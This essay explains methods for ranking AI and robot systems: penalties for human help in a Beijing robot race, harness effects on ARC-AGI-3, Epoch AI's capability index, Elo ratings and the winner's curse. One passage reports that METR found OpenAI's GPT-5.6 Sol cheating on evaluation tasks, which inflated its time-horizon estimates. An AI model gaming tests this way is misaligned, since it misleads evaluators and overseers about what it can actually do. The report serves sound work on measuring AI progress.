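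The organisers were right to announce their rule on human help before the race, which chart makers often fail to do. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) said in December, four months before the race, that non-autonomous results would be subject to a coefficient, so nobody could choose the penalty after seeing the times to produce a particular winner.

Another Beijing competition that year, the August 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, used a much heavier penalty. In practical events that didn't require full autonomy, a teleoperated robot could get at most half the available points, so a perfect teleoperated performance would tie with an autonomous one that was half as good. The penalty factors of 1.2 and 2 aren't wrong, but neither is based on a measurement of how much the operator contributes.

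A fixed factor also assumes that a person helps by the same proportion in every task, which is unlikely. Running along a marked road needs few decisions, while passing a baton needs two robots to adjust to each other at speed. In the Games' 4×100-metre relay, which had to be fully autonomous, only one team completed the race and reached the final, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). It won in 4 minutes 11 seconds, whereas a single Tiangong robot had run 400 metres in 38 seconds at the same Games. There was no remote-controlled relay for comparison, so we can't tell how much an operator would have helped, but there was much more room for help than in the half-marathon.

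### The winner's progress and the field's

The half-marathon's winning time fell from 2:40:42 in 2025 to 50:26 in 2026, which makes the 2026 winner 3.2 times as fast. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide most of the robots throughout the 2025 race. The 2026 winner did its own navigation, so the progress was greater than the change in speed alone.

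The field's progress is much harder to measure. Six robots finished in 2025, out of 20 according to Xinhua or 21 according to Asia Times, so the median entrant had no finishing time.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 or 21 | More than 100 |
| Finishers | 6 | Unknown |
| First place | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Second place | 3:37 | About 51 minutes |
| Third place | 4:50 | About 53 minutes |
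| Median entrant | Did not finish | Unknown |

Asia Times reports that the third of the six finishers in 2025 took 4 hours 50 minutes, almost twice the winning time. The median finishing time was therefore at least 4 hours 50 minutes. Only the first two would have finished within the 2026 limit of 3 hours 40 minutes.

For 2026, the race-day accounts from Xinhua and Beijing Municipal Government give the winner's time and the number of teams, but not the number of finishers or a typical time. Associated Press describes one robot that fell flat at the start, and one of Xinhua's photographs shows a robot riding on its support vehicle. *Humanoid robots outrun humans at Beijing's second robot half marathon*, from The Decoder, reports that several robots finished more than ten minutes ahead of the human winners, but this doesn't show how the middle of the field of more than 100 performed.

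The followers seem to be catching up if each podium place is counted separately. Second place improved by a factor of about 4.3 and third place by about 5.5, both more than first place, and the gap between first and third shrank from over two hours to less than three minutes. However, all three robots on the 2026 podium were the same Honor model, so a chart that counts robot models would combine them into one entry, and the gap to the next model could be much larger than three minutes.

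Fortune reported that the winner of the 2025 race was tailor-made for it, while many of the other robots weren't designed to run fast enough to finish in time. Some of the improvement in 2026 could therefore come from more teams building robots specifically for running. That would still be progress at running, but it would tell us less about humanoids in general than a threefold increase in speed might suggest.

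The share of autonomous robots is the best available sign that the field changed. IDC puts it at 38% of the 2026 teams, or roughly 40 teams, whereas most robots in the 2025 race had an operator. The penalty in the new rule gave teams a strong reason to enter the autonomous category, so the figure partly reflects that incentive. It also counts robots that tried to navigate on their own, and we don't know how many of them finished.

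Global Times reports a similar shift at the Games. A referee who worked there in both years said that many events used to rely on remote control and that more robots were now competing autonomously, particularly in running. He officiated the high jump, so his account is an informed impression rather than a count.

### Five ways to score the help

The simplest rule is to exclude any result that involved a person, as Epoch AI does when it grades what robots can do. This suits a reader who wants to know when a robot first did a task unaided, but it discards information about how much help each robot needed. A warehouse robot that needs help once a day would get the same empty cell as one that needs an operator all the time, even though the first could be very useful. If the rule is strict enough, companies may also be tempted not to disclose small amounts of help.

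Listing results in a separate column for each level of human help keeps the information without treating the results as equivalent. The Beijing race would then have two leaders, at 48:19 with remote control and 50:26 with autonomous navigation. Readers would not get a single winner, which is a drawback, but the race had a single ranking only because the organisers had decided how much credit to give for autonomy.

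A fixed penalty produces one ranking and needs very little data, but two careful people can choose different penalties and get different winners. A chart maker who has to use one should choose it before seeing the results and print the break-even factor beside the ranking. A reader who sees "1.044" can then judge whether unaided navigation deserves a larger factor.

Counting interventions per hour works better for robots that are mostly autonomous. It can show improvement that a yes-or-no rule would miss, such as a fall from ten interventions an hour to one. But the count weights every intervention equally. If one robot needs four three-minute interventions an hour and another needs twelve ten-second interventions, the second has three times as many but takes up two minutes of a person's time, compared with twelve for the first.

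A slow robot can have few interventions per hour because it attempts few tasks. Counting interventions per task avoids this problem. Neither measure is reliable unless the chart maker knows how operators decide when to step in, since a cautious operator may take over when the robot would not have made a mistake.

Output per operator-hour measures how much work a person's time produces:

output per operator-hour = tasks completed ÷ hours of operator time

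Suppose Robot A completes 20 tasks an hour and needs 12 minutes of help in that time. Twelve minutes is a fifth of an hour, so A completes 100 tasks per operator-hour. Robot B completes 30 tasks an hour under constant human control, or 30 tasks per operator-hour. B is faster, but A completes more than three times as many tasks per hour of a person's attention.

Each robot like A needs a fifth of an operator's time, so one operator could look after five of them without delays only if no two needed help at once. If the robots get stuck independently, at least two of the five would need help at the same moment about 26% of the time. With three robots the figure is about 10%. An employer would have to accept some waiting or hire more than one operator for every five robots.

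Output per operator-hour goes wrong at the other extreme. A robot that never needs help but completes one task a day has an infinite score, because its operator time is zero. The chart should therefore also show tasks per hour. A buyer can combine the two into a cost per task:

cost per task = (robot's hourly cost + operator's hourly wage × share of the hour spent helping) ÷ tasks per hour

The table applies this to A and B, with an invented cost of $10 an hour for either robot.

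| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per hour | 20 | 30 |
| Operator-minutes per hour | 12 | 60 |
| Tasks per operator-hour | 100 | 30 |
| Cost per task if the operator earns $30 an hour | $0.80 | $1.33 |
| Cost per task if the operator earns $5 an hour | $0.55 | $0.50 |

The order changes when the operator earns about $7 an hour. Below that wage, constant teleoperation is cheaper, even though B's software does nothing. A company could therefore profit from teleoperated robots without making any progress in autonomy, so its sales would be poor evidence about its software.

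For most charts, the best choice is a separate column for each level of help, with operator-minutes recorded wherever a person took over or gave advice. Readers can use those minutes to work out the other measures, but they can't recover the minutes from a penalised score. All five methods depend on the maker disclosing the help.

### Harnesses, interventions and cheating in language models

People can help language models in ways comparable to steering a robot's arms. Some of this help comes before the test starts, when people build the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

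GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that humans can solve. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness used for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context (the information available to it as it works). The Foundation published both scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference doesn't show improvement in the model over time.

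People helped the model reach 99.9% by writing software that suited it in advance, but nobody steered it during the puzzles, as they would in a teleoperated result. There are good reasons to count this score. If customers get the same features with the model, they'll be using the two together, and a standard harness could hold back a model that was built to work with different tools. The 99.9% is the relevant figure for a reader who wants to know whether any AI system can solve these puzzles.

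Astra's 99.9%, obtained with OpenAI's features, should not be compared with other models' scores on the standard harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. Astra leads it by about 33 points on the score that the ARC Prize Foundation treats as like-for-like, and by about 70 points if the chart uses 99.9%. The larger lead would include OpenAI's work on the harness without giving Anthropic, which makes Claude, a chance to do the same. A chart should list "Astra with the standard harness" and "Astra with OpenAI's features" as separate entries, and rank models only within one harness.

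People can also step in while a language model works. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that its systems had reached the level of an "automated research intern", which can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks had needed human intervention.

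These were all successes, so the figure can't be read as a failure rate. To find how often the system succeeded alone, we would need to know how many tasks it attempted:

unaided success rate = overall success rate × share of successes without intervention

If the software succeeded on 80% of its tasks, for example, it completed fewer than 40% without help. If it succeeded on 50%, it completed fewer than 25% without help. A chart that listed only the overall success rate would credit the software for the human help, just as a chart of the fastest half-marathon times would.

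The amount of help matters as much as its frequency. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting a six-hour task gets 36 hours of work for each hour of their own time. If the correction takes three hours, they get only two. Both would count as one intervention, so OpenAI's "over half" could describe a system that saves a great deal of effort or one that saves fairly little. The figure is most useful as a warning against treating OpenAI's research intern as an unaided researcher.

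Cheating by the model creates a scoring problem similar to that of human help, because a test can record a success that the model didn't achieve in the intended way. METR ran into this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and published three estimates of the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The estimates differ only in how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating. Counting these attempts as failures must give the lowest estimate, leaving them out the middle one, and counting them as successes the highest.

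The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time of these horizons at roughly four months. At that rate, the scoring rule makes as much difference as about a year and a half of progress.

Of the three estimates, 11.3 hours is the best to plot. It may be too low, because the model might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if cheating hadn't been possible. But the estimate of over 270 hours is of little use to someone who wants the work done properly, since it includes credit for results they would reject. The 11.3-hour estimate is also the only one within the test's range, as METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three as robust, so a chart should mark the point as uncertain and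 state beside it that cheating counted as failure.

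## Putting different systems on one scale

AI systems' scores often come from different tests. Ranking the raw scores together would be a mistake, because a percentage depends on the test as well as the system. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on practice questions for an American high-school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. A model that had taken only FrontierMath and scored 30% would probably be better at mathematics than GPT-5 mini, even though 30% is lower than 78%.

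Tests also differ in their lowest and highest possible scores. Guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%, and faulty questions can put full marks out of reach. The original version of FrontierMath's hardest tier had an error rate of 40%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a correction for both problems, which amounts to:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (highest possible score − guessing score)

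A raw 70% on four-option questions becomes 60%, and a raw 30% on the faulty FrontierMath tier becomes 50%.

Evaluation settings can also change a score, as the harness did for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI points out that testers often don't report settings such as prompt wording.

### Averaging benchmarks

The simplest solution is to give every model the same tests and take a weighted average of the scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, publishes an index of this kind. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company gives all models instructions without worked examples and uses standard settings unless a model's developer recommends a different level of randomness.

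An average of test scores is easy to check, but which system ranks first can depend on the weights. Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model Y scores 80% and 32%. With equal weights, Y leads by 56 to 55. X leads if the easy test has more than about 55% of the weight, and there may be no good reason to choose a weight of 50% over one of 60%.

Missing results are a bigger problem. Suppose model Z has only one score, 88% on the easy test. Z comes first with 88 if the chart maker averages whatever scores exist, but last with 44 if a missing score counts as zero. It's safer to leave Z out, but leaving out every model with a missing score would exclude most models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

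A test on which every model scores near the top does little to separate them but still carries its full weight in the average. If X and Y both scored 99% on a third test, Y's lead would shrink from 1 point to 0.67. The chart maker can replace the test with a harder one, but then this year's averages aren't comparable with last year's. A specialized model's average also depends on how much weight its subject gets, so adding another coding test would help a model that is mainly good at coding.

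### The latent-ability model behind the ECI

The ECI relies on a different method, item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It assumes that each model has a single underlying (latent) ability, and estimates that ability from whichever tests the model has taken:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's steepness, or how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To get the ability from a score p, the formula can be turned round:

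C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

Suppose that a = 1 for two tests, and that two models have each taken only one of them.

| | Test difficulty (D) | Score | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Ability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| Model B | 1.5 | 30% | −0.85 | 0.65 |

Model B ranks higher than Model A, even though it scored 50 points lower, because its test was much harder. The formula also predicts that B would score about 84% on A's test and that A would score about 25% on B's.

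This example started with known difficulties, but in practice we have to estimate them from the scores of models that took both tests. Suppose a third model scored 75% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Its ability is the same in both cases, so the difference in scores must come from the tests. The value of ln(p / (1 − p)) is 1.10 for the first score and −1.39 for the second, so the tests are about 2.5 units apart in difficulty, as in the table.

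If the third model had scored 25% on the hard test instead of 20%, the tests would be only 2.2 units apart. B's ability would then be 0.35, and A would lead, even though A's and B's scores hadn't changed. With so little overlap, a few points on another model's score can change the ranking. If no model had taken both tests, we couldn't compare A and B at all.

In practice, fits use many linking models and estimate every C, D and a together. Ho and colleagues used least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, a Bayesian model that produces a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty.

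Two sets of scores can still be incomparable if they overlap too little. *Epoch AI* (2026), a page of outside notes about the institute, reports that Anthropic built its own version of the ECI with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link those benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's internal scores can't go on the same chart as Epoch AI's.

A test's steepness affects how large a score gap a given lead produces. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's scale, 145.4, but their steepness values are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. When a model's ECI rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The steeper test better separates models close to its difficulty, while the shallower one is useful over a wider range.

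### Anchors and settings

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Neither would stretching the scale, if every value of a shrank in proportion. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point and a unit. Ho and colleagues used an old benchmark, WinoGrande, as their reference point, which gave GPT-5 an ability of about 2.65. The ECI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

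The anchor models' scores are fixed by definition, so they have no uncertainty. The range around any other model's score shows the uncertainty in its position relative to the anchors. These ranges can be wide enough to leave the order of two models uncertain. In one set of Epoch AI's estimates, o3 scored 147.1, with a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with a range from 142.6 to 147.3. o3 was probably ahead, but the ranges overlap.

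Many models can also run at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking before they answer. Epoch AI used to score each setting separately. For example, Epoch AI's *o1 (high)* gives that setting its own ECI of 141. Epoch AI now combines a model's settings by taking the highest score any of them achieved on each benchmark. It does this only for models with the same name and release day, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro still have separate entries.

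Taking a model's highest score on each benchmark across all its settings shows what it can do at its best, which is Epoch AI's aim. But if one setting is best at mathematics and another at coding, the combined entry will show a set of scores that no single setting achieves. The rule also favours models tested at many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores is more likely to have benefited from luck.

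### Where the ECI can mislead

The ECI estimates a model's ability from the scores that exist, without filling in missing results or counting them as zero. This works well if the gaps are unrelated to how the model would have scored, but developers may publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

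To get an ECI, a model now needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90%. This rule excludes models with too little useful evidence, but it would also exclude a model that scored above 90% on every test. The index therefore needs enough hard tests to rank the best models.

Scores near the ceiling are also less informative. On tests with the same steepness, a rise from 95% to 99% implies as large a gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 84%, so a few faulty questions can make models look much further apart than they are. Epoch AI's current fit allows for this. Under its assumptions about noise, a score of 99% measures ability only about a fifth as precisely as a score of 50% on the same test. Very hard tests have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them.

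A single number can't describe a specialist properly. Suppose model B in the worked example takes the easy test and scores 60% instead of the 84% the formula predicts. Its two results now imply abilities of −0.60 and 0.65, which average 0.03. B now ranks below A, though it may still be the better choice for hard problems.

Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. They also found that several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better. The statistical model in *AI Cartography* (2026) allows for such differences by giving each language model a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark.

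Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. That model could lead a mathematics chart but trail on a general one. The separate indices can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

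The ECI has no list of weights, but its makers influence the result by choosing the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Epoch AI's current list of 59 benchmarks has separate entries for FrontierMath's hardest tier and its easier ones, and for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Separating them is reasonable because they differ in difficulty, but a model that is good at FrontierMath or ARC-AGI problems gets credit more than once. The list also includes METR's time horizons, so agreement between the ECI and METR's chart isn't fully independent evidence.

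The general trend doesn't seem to depend much on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks, and the median rate of progress was almost the same as in the full data. This supports the estimate of progress over time, but it doesn't show that two systems with close scores would keep their order.

Researchers also disagree about whether the distances between scores mean anything. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that the assumed S-shaped curve determines these distances, and that other curves could fit the data just as well. Ho and colleagues' own check supports this objection. They replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about equally well.

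Lewis's objection is much weaker when applied to the order of the models. He accepts that the broad picture would hold with a different curve, and finds a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and plain ranks. The ECI is therefore more reliable for showing which model is ahead, when the ranges are clearly apart, than for showing how far ahead it is.

### Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

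A chart maker can also compare two systems on the same task and record which did better. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the answer they prefer. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the votes into a scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points gives A a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%, or odds of ten to one. This is the ECI's formula with an opponent in place of a test. The ratings measure how often a system wins, and Lewis warns against reading more into them. A model that wins a coding contest 99.9% of the time isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

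The original Elo method updates both ratings after every match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With K = 4, the value the *Guide* gives for Chatbot Arena, beating an equal opponent adds 2 points and beating one rated 400 points higher adds 3.6. Because the final ratings depend partly on the order of the matches, *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) also uses the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula for the probability of winning but fits all the results at once.

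*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to physical robots. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and surroundings. Each evaluator ran two control policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and said which they preferred. The first study included seven policies and 612 comparisons.

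Robot tasks vary so much that a plain Bradley–Terry model can mistake the effect of the task for a difference between policies. Atreya and colleagues added a task-aware version, which sorts the comparisons into types of task and estimates how difficult each type is for each policy. For one type of task, the formula is:

chance that A beats B = (chance that A copes) × (1 − chance that B copes)

If both policies have a 95% chance of succeeding at a task, A wins only about 5% of the time, and so does B. If both have a 50% chance, each wins 25% of the time. Results on tasks that are too easy or too hard are therefore weak evidence of which policy is better. Fixed benchmarks have the same ceiling problem, but here evaluators can choose harder tasks as the policies improve.

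To check RoboArena's rankings, the researchers built a reference ranking by running all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total. RoboArena's rankings matched it much better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did, and they were already accurate after about 100 comparisons. The check somewhat favours RoboArena because the reference ranking used RoboArena's own tasks, but the result is still a good reason to prefer varied tasks to a small fixed set when ranking general-purpose robots.

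Two systems can get comparable ratings without being tested against each other, as long as they have opponents in common. But a rating based on few matches can be badly wrong. *AnyRank* (2026) re-ranked 15 RoboArena policies and found that the Bradley–Terry model placed some policies with few trials near the top, even though the data couldn't separate many of the 15. The paper's own method leaves a pair unranked when the data can't separate them. RoboArena later withdrew some of the 15 policies because they had too few evaluations.

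Missing comparisons can also reflect people's choices. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena often didn't finish their assigned comparisons. If people are more likely to abandon a comparison when a policy they favour is losing, that policy's rating will be too high. RoboArena now marks policies with few results.

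How draws are counted can change the size of a lead. Suppose A beats B six times, loses four times and draws 90 times. *GenArena* (2026), which ranks image generators, counts a draw as half a win for each side, which would put A about 7 points ahead. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which ranks robot policies, excludes draws, which would put A about 70 points ahead. Counting draws is better for readers who want to know how often the choice of system will matter.

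A system that wins every match would have an infinite rating, because no finite lead gives a 100% chance of winning. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) solves this by adding one imaginary draw against an opponent of average rating. If all the real opponents are average too, a system that wins all of its 10 matches is rated about 530 points above them, and one that wins all of its 100 matches is rated about 920 points above them. An unbeaten leader's rating can therefore depend heavily on how many matches it has played.

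A specialist's rating depends on which tasks evaluators choose. A policy that is excellent at folding cloth will rank low if most evaluators ask it to put blocks in a bowl, but could rank first if they all ask it to fold laundry.

Like RoboDojo's two tests, robot leaderboards can have different leaders because they test different policies. On RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark run by the chip company NVIDIA, NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy moved ahead of π0.5 and DreamZero. On RoboArena, a policy called Spirit, which RoboLab-120 hadn't tested, was competing for first place, based on few results. NVIDIA says its ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. That can be true even if the two have different leaders, since a strong correlation only requires that good policies mostly rank above bad ones on both lists.

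### Levels judged by experts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses written descriptions to define the levels of its AI Capability Indicators. Experts rated the most advanced AI systems in nine areas, on scales from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. The published ratings describe systems as of November 2024, nine months before GPT-5 was released.

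| Level | Areas |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; robotic intelligence |

To reach a level, a system must consistently and reliably show most of the abilities the level describes. Some vision systems had shown limited level 4 abilities, but they weren't reliable enough, so vision stayed at level 3. Language models only just reached level 3 for language, partly because they invented false information. The word "most" leaves the experts some discretion in borderline cases like this, and the OECD says many researchers may disagree with its ratings.

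Experts can rate systems that have never taken the same test, but systems at the same level can have very different abilities. For social interaction, the OECD puts both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2. GPT-4o has strong social memory but no body, while AIBO has a body and basic perception but is much worse at solving problems.

A specialized system can set the rating for a whole area. The OECD puts creativity at level 3 because of systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that found surprising strategies, while typical language models are only at level 2. Specialized systems don't always raise the rating. Some planning programs are better than any human at narrow tasks such as logistics, but they reach only level 2 for problem solving because the higher levels require broader abilities.

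The scales still have room at the top, since the experts put nothing above level 3. But they are coarse. A system can improve a great deal without reaching the next level, and the scales can't rank two systems at the same level. The indicators are useful for explaining to the public what AI can and can't do in each area. They don't identify an overall leader, because the nine ratings reflect the best performance in each area, which may come from different systems.

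## Drawing the leader's line and correcting it for luck

The OECD's levels are too coarse for a record line, but a chart maker can draw one from a finer scale, such as the ECI or METR's time horizons. Deciding how far to trust the line is harder than drawing it, because the top score is usually due partly to luck and the best system may not be on the chart.

### From a list of scores to a line

A record line takes three steps:

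1. Sort the systems by release date.
2. Go down the list and keep each system that scores higher than all the earlier ones.
3. Fit a trend to the systems that remain.

For example, the reasoning model o1 held the record in Epoch AI's scores at the start of 2025, with 142.7. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out over the next two months and scored between 139.7 and 141.8, so they are not on the leader's line. Gemini 2.5 Pro is on it because it scored 144.6 at the end of March, and so is o3, which scored 147.1 in April. OpenAI released o4-mini on the same day as o3, and its score of 146.4 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. When two models released on the same day both beat the record, Epoch AI counts only the higher score, so o4-mini is not on the line.

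For the trend, Epoch AI fits a straight line by least squares, which gives this slope:

slope = Σ(t − mean t)(y − mean y) / Σ(t − mean t)²

Here t is a record-setter's release date in years and y is its score. For the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, the slope is 14 points a year. A line drawn from the first of them to the last would rise by 14.9 points a year, but it would depend on only two of the 13 scores.

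A trend fitted only to record-setters leaves out the time since the last record. By 1 September 2026, when Epoch AI collected its data, Claude Fable 5's record of 9 June had stood for 12 weeks, the longest wait since March 2025. The record line was still at 162.5, while the fitted trend had climbed to about 165.2. The record line shows the best score available on a given day, while the trend is for estimating the rate of progress.

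### Seventeen records on the ECI

Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in a row took the ECI record.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Lead over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (starting point) | March 2023 | 126.19 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.61 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.00 | 1.20 |
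| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 |
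| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 |

Nine of the 17 records moved the lead to a different company. In the other eight, OpenAI beat its own model. A headline about "17 changes of lead" would therefore be accurate only if it referred to models.

The records also differ a lot in size. The first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, account for about a third of the total rise. Each of four records beat the one before it by less than a point, and any of these four could disappear from a later version of the chart if new test results changed the estimates slightly.

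Epoch AI fits separate trends to the two kinds of model, and finds a slope of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. A single line from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 would rise by about 11 points a year, so the choice matters a good deal to anyone who extends the line. Splitting the data in September 2024 makes sense because developers introduced reasoning models then, and an earlier Epoch AI report found evidence of a break in the trend. But the choice of date should rest on something other than the scores, because a chart maker who looks for the steepest recent stretch will nearly always find an acceleration.

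Epoch AI also publishes a range around the trend, which it calculated by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and allowing for how far individual record-setters fall from it. For a model that takes the record in early December 2026, the central estimate is 168.8 and the 90% range is 165.2 to 175.0. That range spans about ten points, or about eight months of progress at the current slope. A new record almost anywhere within it would not be evidence that the trend had changed.

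### Which models METR measures

METR's time horizons grow by multiplication, so a straight line fits their logarithms better than the horizons themselves. The slope then gives a doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / slope of ln(horizon)

Two records alone give a poor estimate of the doubling time. In METR's January 2026 figures, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released 109 days later, had one of 320 minutes. That pair implies a doubling time of about 188 days, while METR's trend since 2024, which uses more models, implies 89 days. The horizons are also uncertain, with 95% ranges of 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so the newer model's lead could be mostly noise.

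The January figures came from a larger set of tasks, and METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR said it left out the rest because some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been so far behind the frontier when they came out that they were unlikely to affect the trend.

When drawing a record line, it makes sense to leave out models that never held the record, because they can't move the line and testing them costs money. The same choice would distort an average. Record-setters made up 17 of the 33 models in the old set and 11 of the 14 in the new one, so the new set's mean would be higher even if nothing had improved.

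The new set also lost some former record-setters. By METR's old estimates, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each set a record in the second half of 2025, with horizons of 109, 114 and 173 minutes, and none of them has a new estimate. The effect on the trend is probably small, because all three fall between models that METR did test again. (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also missing, but METR kept their old estimates for its longest trend.)

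Changing the tasks made more difference. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. This made the line steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty and are better overall, but a reader who saw only the new trend might mistake the effect of the new tasks for faster progress in AI.

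Leaving out a model is riskier when nobody has measured it. METR knew from earlier tests which old models were laggards, but it has no such evidence about a new model it hasn't tested. Its warning that the chart isn't a complete record matters so much for the leader because the end of the record line will be too low if the missing model is a leader rather than a laggard, which wouldn't affect the line.

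### Why the top score is probably too high

Every measured score is the system's true ability plus some error. The error can be positive or negative, but a system is more likely to come first if its error is positive. The highest of several noisy scores therefore tends to overstate the system's true ability, which statisticians call the winner's curse. This bias comes from picking the highest score, so it can occur even when each score is unbiased on its own.

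Suppose n systems are equally good and their scores have independent, bell-shaped errors with standard deviation s. The table gives the average amount by which the top score is too high.

| Number of equal systems | Top score too high by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 20 | 1.87s |

With two systems, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the distance between them. The average has no bias, so the bias in the higher score is half the average distance. That distance comes from the difference between the two errors, which has a standard deviation of 1.41s. Ignoring its sign, such a difference averages about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the bias is half of 0.8 × 1.41s, or about 0.56s.

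Epoch AI's published ranges can be used to estimate s for language models. The 90% range for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, a width of 3.2 points. If the error is normally distributed, a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so s is about 1. If ten models were equally good and each had this much error, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. At 14 points a year, that's 1.3 months of progress.

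Newer models have wider ranges. Claude Fable 5's runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies an s of about 2, and the same calculation gives 3 points, or about two and a half months. That is probably too pessimistic, because the newest models share some of the error. For example, a mistake about the size of a point on the ECI would move every model above the GPT-5 anchor up or down together, which could make the leader's score wrong without changing which model leads.

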